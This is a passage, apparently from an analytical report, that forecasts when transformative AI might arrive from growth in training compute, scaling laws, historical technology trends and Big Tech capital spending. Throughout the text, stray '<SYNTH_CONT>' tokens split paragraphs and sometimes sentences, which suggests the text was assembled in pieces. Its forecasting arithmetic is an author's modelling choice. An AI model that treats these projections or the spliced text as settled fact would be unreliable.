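| Even over ten orders | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Even over twenty orders | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| Ten orders, peak in the middle | 14% | 40% | 46% |
| Ten orders, highest at the start | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Even over ten orders, with 20% for "no amount is enough" | 21% | 21% | 58% |

The middle peak is the least favorable to the argument. Success is almost three times as likely to come during the slow period as during the fast run, because developers reach the most probable values only after growth has slowed. The average chance per year still falls, but to half (from 3.6 percentage points to 1.8) rather than to a sixth.

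The fourth row best fits the performance of the 2026 systems, which favors the lower anchors. It is also the only row in which the chance of success by the end of the fast run is almost 50%. Someone who thinks a transformative system will probably arrive by 2030 is therefore relying on evidence that current systems are close, as well as on how fast compute is growing.

If compute reaches 2e29 FLOP and no transformative system appears, the ten-order even spread loses 26 percentage points of probability, and we rescale the remaining 74 to 100. The next order of magnitude then has a 13.5 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent. But at 1.3x growth per year, compute takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, so the chance is about 1.5 percent in the first year and 15 percent over the first decade.

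Under the even spread, each failure makes the next order of magnitude more likely to succeed, because the method assumes success by the end of the range and fewer places remain where the requirement could be. Davidson's trials instead treat every failure as evidence that success is hard, so the chance falls. If that method also starts with a 10 percent chance for the first order of magnitude, the chance for the next one falls to about 8 percent after 2.6 orders of magnitude without success. Davidson recommends the even spread only to people who think AGI is very likely by the time compute reaches the level of evolution.

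Assigning some probability to no amount of compute being enough gives a result between these two. In the last row of the table, that probability starts at 20 percent and rises to 25 percent if the fast run fails. The chance for the next order of magnitude rises only from 8 to 10 percent.

How strongly past failures count as evidence also depends on the starting date. Counting from 1956, failure over many orders of magnitude of compute looks like substantial evidence that AGI is hard. Most of those failures are very weak evidence if the count starts only when developers could afford to run something as large as a brain. Davidson gave both starting points equal weight in the compute-based estimate.

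These calculations use only whether AGI has arrived. By 2030, forecasters will also know what a model trained with 2e29 FLOP can do. If it can do nearly all of a researcher's job, they should expect AGI soon even if compute is growing slowly. If it is barely better than its predecessors, they should lower their estimates by more than these formulas imply. Epoch AI lists the lack of such evidence among the main weaknesses of Davidson's framework. Davidson left it out deliberately, to find a starting point that forecasters could then adjust using other evidence.

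### Why spread the probability evenly?

The usual justification for spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude is that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the requirement. Spreading it evenly over the number of operations would put 90 percent of it in the top order of magnitude of the range and almost none below 2e29 FLOP, which hardly anyone believes. Counting in orders of magnitude, as Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* urges, treats each tenfold increase as a similar step forward, an assumption Davidson makes explicitly.

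This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance about compute, but ignorance about other quantities leads to different results. Someone equally unsure how many years of work AGI needs could treat each calendar year as a trial, and then a slowdown in compute would not affect the forecast. Choosing to measure progress in compute determines much of the conclusion, so that choice needs its own evidence.

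The width of the range is also a judgment. Ten orders of magnitude above 5e26 FLOP is 5e36, a little below Cotra's evolution median of about 1e38 after adjusting for algorithmic progress of 3x per year since 2020. Twenty orders would go far beyond even the unadjusted median of 1e41. Ten to fifteen orders is therefore a sensible width for people who accept evolution as a rough upper limit, and at that width the fast run adds between 17 and 26 percentage points.

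In the study of algorithms, once researchers know that a slow method can solve a problem, they often find another that needs many orders of magnitude less computation. So if 1e40 operations would be enough for some kind of search, it's reasonable to give decent odds to finding a method that needs only 1e30. But an upper bound on the compute needed by something like evolution doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained on text and practice problems will succeed with the same amount, because its improvement could level off first.

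*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* tries to address this disagreement by asking what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute, and how likely that is to include transformative AI. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is 3e35 FLOP, near the top of the ten-order range. People who answer "very likely" accept that compute can be enough. A millionfold increase over GPT-3 would be 3e29 FLOP, close to what developers may reach by 2030. Their answer doesn't give the probability of success at that level, so the even spread assumes one.

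### If the missing piece is an idea

Some researchers doubt that more compute will produce the missing abilities. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, titled "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research", OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One side in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate, argues that language models mainly copy ideas, while children form a concept such as "chair" largely for themselves and then learn the word for it. This argument is harder to maintain now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that the missing ability was learning on the job over months, as a human employee does. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would manage this by 2032.

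If the missing piece is an idea, the effect on the forecast depends on how that idea relates to compute. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that compute is what matters, with the even spread over ten orders, and a 50 percent chance that everything depends on an idea with a 3 percent chance of being found each year. The combined yearly chance is then about 5 percent during fast growth and 2 percent after it, which is still a clear drop but much smaller than a sixfold one.

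A system may also need both enough compute and a new idea. Researchers can keep looking for the idea after compute growth slows, because the compute stays available. If finding it takes five years on average once there is enough compute, with the same chance each year, only about 8 of the fast run's 26 points of probability fall before the run ends. The other 18 fall afterward, mostly in the following decade. The yearly chance of getting such a system then declines gradually in the 2030s instead of dropping around 2030.

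Defenders of the argument reply that the search for ideas will slow too, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that test them. The workforce also can't keep growing at its recent pace. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Davidson counts each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years as a trial, so a field that stops growing produces fewer trials every year.

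This is a good reply, but the decline would be slow. If the number of researchers has been growing 11 percent a year, Davidson's central figure, and then stays constant, the number of trials per year takes about ten years to halve. Some ideas also take time regardless of resources. Patel notes that training models on math and coding problems with checkable answers looks simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between the release of GPT-4 and that of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind.

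Davidson's final estimate gives 30 percent weight each to theories based on calendar time, researcher-years and compute, and 10 percent to AGI being impossible. The result is an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036. The inputs are now old, but the weights are a useful check on forecasts that rely on compute alone.

### By about 2030, or much later?

The claim that the yearly chance will fall when compute growth slows is fairly robust. It holds for every spread in the table and, to a lesser degree, when ideas matter too. The claim that a transformative system will probably arrive by 2030 is much weaker, since an even spread puts the chance at only 13 to 26 percent. On the arithmetic alone, "much later" is more likely than by 2030.

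The gap between the two dates could also be small. The 23-year wait assumes growth drops straight from 5x to 1.3x per year. If it drops to 2.5x, the recent growth rate of the computing power of new AI chips, the next 26 points take only six and a half years, and the mid-2030s become about as promising as the late 2020s.

Continued algorithmic progress would also narrow the gap. If algorithms keep improving 3x per year, the ten-order spread gives about 12 percentage points a year during fast compute growth and 6 afterward. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.3x per year, the later figure is just over 2 points. "Much later" therefore requires both compute growth and algorithmic progress to slow sharply.

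A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that AI progress trails compute by two or three years, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger runs. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

Fast growth could also end before 2030. In the worked example, each lost year of 5x growth lowers the near-term forecast by 7 points. If fast growth lasted only two years, it would add 14 points instead of 26.

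## What past trends can say about a range no one has reached

In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Lennart Heim and two colleagues extrapolated past growth in training compute. They concluded that even a continuation that was fairly brief compared with how long the growth had already lasted "could place us in novel territory", where someone might well train a transformative system.

This reasoning assumes that compute will keep growing, that performance will keep improving as compute grows, and that some level of performance nobody has seen will transform the economy. Past data support these assumptions to very different degrees. Compute has grown a billionfold since 2012, and we can compare further growth with known limits. Researchers have successfully predicted the performance of larger models several times, though mostly for text prediction rather than particular abilities.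 No AI system has yet transformed the economy, so we have no past data for the third assumption.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

A well-known rule of thumb seems to favor continued growth. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's history. On that assumption, there was a 50 percent chance that the visit fell in the middle half of that history, in which case the Wall would stand for another 2.7 to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit. The physicist Carlton Caves retells the story in a critique of the rule, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000).

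If the moment is random, it is as likely to fall in the first half of something's life as in the second, so there is an even chance that the thing will last at least as long again. More generally:

chance of lasting at least Y times the present age longer = 1 / (1 + Y)

Training compute began growing fast around 2010, about sixteen years ago, so the rule gives the trend an even chance of lasting sixteen more. At 4x per year, compute would grow about 4.3 billion times over that period, from 5e26 to 2e36 FLOP. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3x per year, the cost of the largest run would grow about 3.1x per year. Grok 4 cost $490 million, so the largest run would cost about $32 quadrillion after sixteen years, roughly 260 times the world's current annual output of about $120 trillion. Even if computing power per dollar keeps improving at the recent rate of 1.49x per year, the run would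 cost 30 times world output.

If hardware improves at the slower assumed rate, the largest training run would cost 1 percent of world output in about seven years and all of it in eleven. Yet Gott's rule gives the trend a 59 percent chance of lasting more than eleven years.

Caves traced the error to the moment when the observer learns the age. Someone who knows only that a thing is in progress can reasonably assume they are at a random point in its life. Once they know its age, they can rule out shorter lifespans, but for longer ones they have to rely on what they already knew about how long such things last. Caves (2008), in a second paper called *Predicting future duration from present age*, gives the correct formula:

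chance of lasting at least t more years = S(age + t) / S(age)

Here S(x) is the chance, judged before learning the age, that something of this kind lasts at least x years. The formula matches Gott's rule only if S(x) is inversely proportional to x, which means that no lifespan is typical. Caves therefore recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Human life has one, yet the rule gives a 50-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150.

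Compute growth has a time scale too, because we know roughly what a training run costs and how much the world produces. If we keep Gott's assumption about S but rule out any lifespan that would push the cost above 1 percent of world output, the median remaining life of the trend falls from sixteen years to about three. Letting the cost reach all of world output raises the median only to about four. The exact limit matters much less than the fact that there is one, because growth this fast goes from a low limit to a high one in a few years.

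Base rates also improve on the rule. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. Under the rule, they had a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. If every club were equally likely to win, their chance would have been roughly one in thirty each year, or 26 percent by 2005. They won in 2005. One win is weak evidence, but the number of clubs was clearly more relevant to their chances than the length of the drought.

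The rule's estimate also depends on the starting date. The trend in frontier language models dates from 2020, which would give it an even chance of lasting six more years. Counting from the first machine learning systems of the 1950s would raise that to more than seventy years.

### Other technologies that grew fast

The history of similar trends might be a better guide than age. Epoch AI has compared training compute with three technologies during their fastest growth. The table adds the number of transistors on leading chips. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years.

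| | Growth per year | Period | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone adoption | 2x | 1980 to 1987 | About 130x |
| Solar capacity | 1.5x | 2001 to 2010 | About 40x |
| Human genome sequencing | 3.3x | 2008 to 2015 | About 4,300x |
| Transistors per chip | 1.4x | 1972 to 2022 | 33 million x |
| Largest AI training runs | 5x | 2012 to 2025 | 1 billion x |

Training compute has grown faster than phones, solar power, sequencing or Moore's law, and of these only Moore's law has lasted longer. The growth in compute looks less exceptional when split into phases. Growth of more than 10x per year lasted about five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and the current phase of about 5x per year has lasted around six. Across these trends, growth above 2x per year has tended to last less than a decade. But the periods for phones, solar power and sequencing cover only their fastest years, so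 they were bound to be short. Four cases are also too few to give a reliable base rate.

How each trend was sustained is more informative than how long it lasted. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law survived because companies kept increasing their research effort to compensate. They could do this for decades because the required increase was only about 7 percent a year. Spending on training runs has been growing 3.5x per year, a rate nobody can sustain for nearly as long.

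Training compute also grew quickly because early runs were tiny and developers could take a rising share of an existing industry. That share has an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so from then on its compute could grow by at most ten times as much as world supply.

Thorstad also gives a cautionary example from population forecasting. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects population to level off at around 11 billion. The model fitted the past well, but it left out the reasons people might have fewer children.

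### How earlier forecasts of compute did

Carey was not the only forecaster to expect limits on spending to end the growth. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that the trend would break within two to three years and said it might already have done so. They extended OpenAI's original trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, and gave three reasons why it had to slow:

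- **Cost.** At the cloud prices of the time, the largest run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen only eleven months later.
- **Chip supply.** By the end of 2025, a single run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. Even if their estimate of supply was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only about a year.
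- **Coordination.** The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Lohn and Musser called the resulting traffic jams arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

They were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last. Had it continued, the largest training run by July 2025 would have used about 5e29 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Grok 4. But the trend had ended years before they wrote. They noticed that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied, yet still described the trend as more or less unbroken until then. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* cites a later analysis by Lohn (2023) that dates the slowdown to around 2017, well before cost could have caused it.

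None of the three obstacles prevented the 5x growth that followed. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 3.9e25 FLOP and about $200 million. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which took about half that much compute. The largest model they discussed was trained on 4,480 GPUs, while Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. They also saw almost no improvement in price-performance since 2017. According to Epoch AI, price-performance was still nearly flat from 2023 through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

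Heim's projections were closer. He and his colleagues assumed that compute was doubling every six months and repeated Carey's calculation to estimate how long it would take growth to slow to the pace of Moore's law. They got 8, 12 or 18 more years, depending on hardware progress, and gave the 8-year scenario 75 percent of the weight. For 2025, Epoch AI projected a largest run of 8e25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1e25 to 1.4e26. At the start of that year, the largest run with a published estimate, Gemini Ultra at 5e25, was inside the range. By July, Grok 4's training run was more than three times the top of the range and had already reached the low end of the 2030 range, 5.1e26.

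Some later forecasts focused on electricity. In 2024 one forecaster gave a 33 percent chance that growth in the number of GPUs per run would slow sharply right after GPT-5. GPT-5 might need 250 megawatts, more than the largest data centers then used, and another tenfold increase would take 2.5 gigawatts. Growth in the largest runs did slow around then, but GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so OpenAI had not simply hit a power limit after a very large run. Transformer attributes the slowdown to a shortage of GPUs and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, and calls it a pause. It may not be entirely over, since Astra probably fell short of the 5x trend.

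The most detailed forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within three years. Dean estimated future AI chip production from the capacity to make advanced chips, package them and supply their memory, then projected how much the leading AI company would use.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | More than 15 million |
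| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million, from 460,000 growing 3.4x | 1.7 million |
| OpenAI's share of the world total | About 7.5 percent, from 5 percent growing 1.5x | 10 to 15 percent |

AI 2027's forecast for OpenAI's compute was very close. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, except possibly for the largest training run. Their best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had trained a model much larger than GPT-4.5, though they were extremely uncertain. A lab's total compute seems easier to forecast than how much of it will go into one model.

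Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts underestimated progress, and that the general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. One reason Todd gives is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Many of the forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and were too low when the new trend continued.

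Some forecasts were accurate or too high. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a math test, at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the forecasters were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test.

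Since mid-2025, compute in the largest training runs has grown more slowly than the earlier trend, while capabilities have advanced faster than most people expected. Epoch AI's capability index for the best models has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over the past two years, the size of the largest run would have predicted progress poorly.

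### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Researchers have tested one part of the link between compute and performance unusually well. Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and data, have repeatedly predicted the loss of models far larger than those used to fit them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such a law to small language models, and GPT-3 stayed close to it over roughly a further hundredfold increase in compute. DeepMind fitted its Chinchilla formula largely to runs of between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP, then used it to design a successful model trained with about 200 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

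This is a good record for extrapolations of two to four orders of magnitude, about the distance from today's runs to 2e29 FLOP. But leading labs now rarely publish the figures needed to repeat the test, and the formulas describe training on text, while developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's team also concluded from the 2020 law that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models. Developers largely did so for two years, until the Chinchilla study showed that training on more data would have worked better.

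The predicted gains also shrink. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer has to multiply compute by about 90 to halve the gap between a model's loss and the unpredictability of the text. Going from 5e26 to 2e29 FLOP would reduce the gap from about 0.08 to 0.03. The formula doesn't predict what a model with the smaller gap could do.

Loss is an average over every token in the text, and an important skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on following a difficult proof. If a model learns to follow such proofs, its loss on those tokens might fall from 5 to 1, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0004. That is less than a hundredth of the improvement expected between 5e26 and 2e29 FLOP, so the loss curve would look equally smooth whether or not the model had learned the skill.

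Long tasks can also make steady improvement look sudden. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the accuracy on each step raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A researcher who tests only the whole task will see almost no difference between a model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time and one that does so 70 percent of the time, but a large jump between 90 and 99 percent. Failure at lower compute can therefore be weak evidence about higher compute. We would expect a score of zero both from a model with one or two orders of magnitude too little compute and from one that could never succeed at any size.

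Mathematics is a recent example. In late 2024, AI scored 2 percent on FrontierMath. In a survey that December, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Less than two years later, researchers used AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd now considers a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. More compute in the final training run accounts for only part of this progress, since reasoning models also brought new training methods and more computation while answering.

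A score that stays at zero as compute grows doesn't favor success either, so measures of partial success are more useful. If accuracy on single steps, or the length of task a model can complete, has stopped improving over several orders of magnitude of compute, that is real evidence against success with ten times more. If either is rising steadily, a score of zero on the full task is much weaker evidence against success.

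### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad mainly argues against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is a much stronger claim than the idea that a few more years of compute growth might be enough for transformative AI. But both claims depend on continued growth, and some of Thorstad's objections apply to both.

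Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and argues that fast growth at one moment does not show that growth will last. Among his four reasons to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In drug development, for example, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Another reason is that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can run faster, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. A third is that physical limits get closer, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

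The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds implausible. He accepts that larger models can gain abilities suddenly, but says defenders of the singularity hypothesis need further argument to show that this possibility has more than a trivial probability.

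These are good reasons to doubt growth over many orders of magnitude, but they are weaker over two or three. Thorstad himself concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Falling productivity also doesn't stop growth while companies can afford to increase their effort, as they did with Moore's law. For compute, the strength of this objection therefore depends on how long spending can keep rising.

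The argument about linear gains depends on the choice of units. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to find plausible measures of intelligence that improve exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. A reasonable candidate appeared a year later in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can do unaided. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, close to the estimated 10.7x yearly growth in effective compute. The match may be a coincidence, since the two rates cover different periods. A model that handles tasks ten times as long is also not necessarily ten times as intelligent, but the length of task it can handle matters more to its economic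 effect than an abstract score for intelligence.

Other replies defend a more modest hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author distinguish a strong version from a weak one, and consider the weak version much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. One commenter objected that linear gains in a model's accuracy require exponential increases in compute. The co-author answered that extra copies of an AI researcher would work on different problems in parallel instead of trying to get one answer right. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short burst of important improvements credible.

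### From performance to economic change

The assumption that some new level of performance will transform the economy has the least support from past data. Two past changes were large enough, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and nobody had measured a quantity like training compute before either one. Scaling laws can't supply the missing evidence because they predict a model's loss, not its economic effects.

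Recent forecasts suggest that this last link, from capabilities to economic effects, is weaker than the others. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though most of them had expected much weaker AI and capabilities advanced years ahead of some forecasts.

Smaller economic effects are measurable. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion by July 2026, ahead of the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. That revenue is still less than 0.1 percent of world output. People used AI for an estimated 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. Progress toward Cotra's lower bar, automating AI research, was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February 2026 that AI was speeding up AI software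 research by less than the scenario implied, mainly because they had overestimated the speedup when the scenario began.

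## How long spending can keep growing

How much compute a lab can buy depends on its budget and on how much computing power each dollar buys. Over a year, therefore:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If compute grows 4x per year while price-performance improves 1.3x, spending has to grow about 3.1x per year. Even if price-performance improves at its recent, faster rate of 1.49x, spending still has to grow 2.7x.

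One percent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, slightly more than the United States spends on defense. The table shows how long three budgets would take to reach 1 percent and 10 percent of world output if they grew 3.1x per year.

| Budget | Starting level | Years to 1 percent | Years to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | $0.49 billion (Grok 4, July 2025) | 6.9 | 9.0 |
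| One lab's yearly spending on compute | $50 billion (OpenAI, 2026) | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| The world's yearly AI capital expenditure | About $1 trillion | 0.2 | 2.2 |

With price-performance improving 1.49x per year, the training run gets about one more year and the other two budgets get eight months at most.

The limit is closer than it looks from the top row, because a final training run takes only a small part of a lab's compute. If the run takes a tenth of the research compute, and research takes half of the total, a lab whose largest run cost 1 percent of world output would be spending 20 percent of world output on compute. Its total compute budget would reach 1 percent much earlier, around 2029, when its largest run would cost about $60 billion.

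The bottom row leaves almost no time for spending to keep growing. Total capital expenditure has been growing much more slowly than 3.1x per year, but the leading labs have kept up their pace by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) examines how far frontier labs can keep increasing their compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x per year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's compute stock grew about 3x in 2025. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation.

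That estimate depends on how quickly buyers install chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, only 12 million were. A longer delay means the labs already had a larger share of running chips and have less room to grow. Companies use much of the remaining compute to recommend content and advertising, serve cloud customers, or run models from smaller developers.

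If the two labs start with 20 percent of the world's stock of compute and grow theirs 4x per year while the world's grows 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5x per year, as sales of new chips have, the two labs would reach 80 percent in about three years, at the end of 2028.

Other labs want the same chips. The five largest developers together probably used a little under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If each developer's compute grew 4x per year while the world's total grew 3x, the five would be using all of it by about mid-2028.

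Taking a larger share also costs more as supply gets tighter. Chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Some of Anthropic's growth came from a competitor's chips, as it agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Labs that rent also depend on a few owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

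Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow 4x per year only if the world's does. Josh You points out that capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. With hardware improving 1.3x per year, it would have to triple, reaching about $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure would be about 8 percent of world output. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

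Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If capital expenditure stayed at its 2026 level and hardware improved 1.3x per year, the compute stock would grow about 1.8x in 2027, 1.6x in 2028 and 1.5x in 2029. This assumes that chipmakers sell 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, and that owners retire few chips. The labs' compute would grow more slowly than before, but they would still have several times as much in 2029 as in 2026.

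### What companies are spending now

Five companies' spending plans for 2026 total as much as $828 billion, mostly for data centers, chips and other AI infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). This spending reduces their free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
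|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $195 to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $135 to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX, including SpaceXAI | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spenders invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Multiplying this 1.84x growth in spending by the 1.49x growth in price-performance gives about 2.7x, close to the measured 2.5x growth in the computing power of new chips.

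Spending may grow more slowly in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion, about 37 percent more than in 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet have both said that their spending will rise substantially. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, the companies would buy roughly twice as much computing power as in 2026. They may still revise their plans upward, as they did in 2026, when their combined forecast rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October.

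Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also signed contracts for years ahead, which makes a sudden collapse in spending less likely. Bloomberg counts $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year ago, and Meta more than $800 billion. These totals aren't comparable with yearly capital expenditure, because some leases run for 30 years and some contracts have nothing to do with data centers.

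Capital expenditure now takes most of the cash that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft generate. Their combined free cash flow over the past four quarters fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year earlier. *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, cites bank analysts who forecast that the four companies' combined spending will exceed what they take in by $64 billion in 2026, $144 billion in 2027 and $186 billion in 2028. These companies could once pay for data centers out of their own profits, but if the forecasts are right, they will increasingly need lenders and shareholders to support the spending.

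Shareholders have become more nervous. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about AI spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel gave a poor forecast. The Nasdaq closed down 2.9 percent and the S&P 500 down 1.8 percent, the worst day for both since June, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

It is too early to see how the fall in share prices will affect construction, because the companies gave their latest spending plans before it happened. Of the four, only Microsoft lowered its forecast. It cut $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

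### Does revenue justify more?

The best argument that spending can keep growing is how fast the labs' revenue is rising. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

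Anthropic has since published third-quarter results, described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second. Even the slower rate would compound to 4.7x per year, faster than the 4x growth of Anthropic's spending on compute. If that rate lasted, Anthropic could keep raising compute spending at the current pace without spending a larger share of its revenue on it.

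Customers also seem to want more compute than they can get. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, despite record capital expenditure. The rise in rental prices supports this, since owners of idle chips would be cutting prices in a glut.

Lenders have also been willing to advance large sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the investors' losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest protected part and 8.5 percent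 on the $4.5 billion without protection. Another $15.2 billion paid for five data centers, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the plan would take about $760 billion, which would test lenders' confidence far more than $50 billion.

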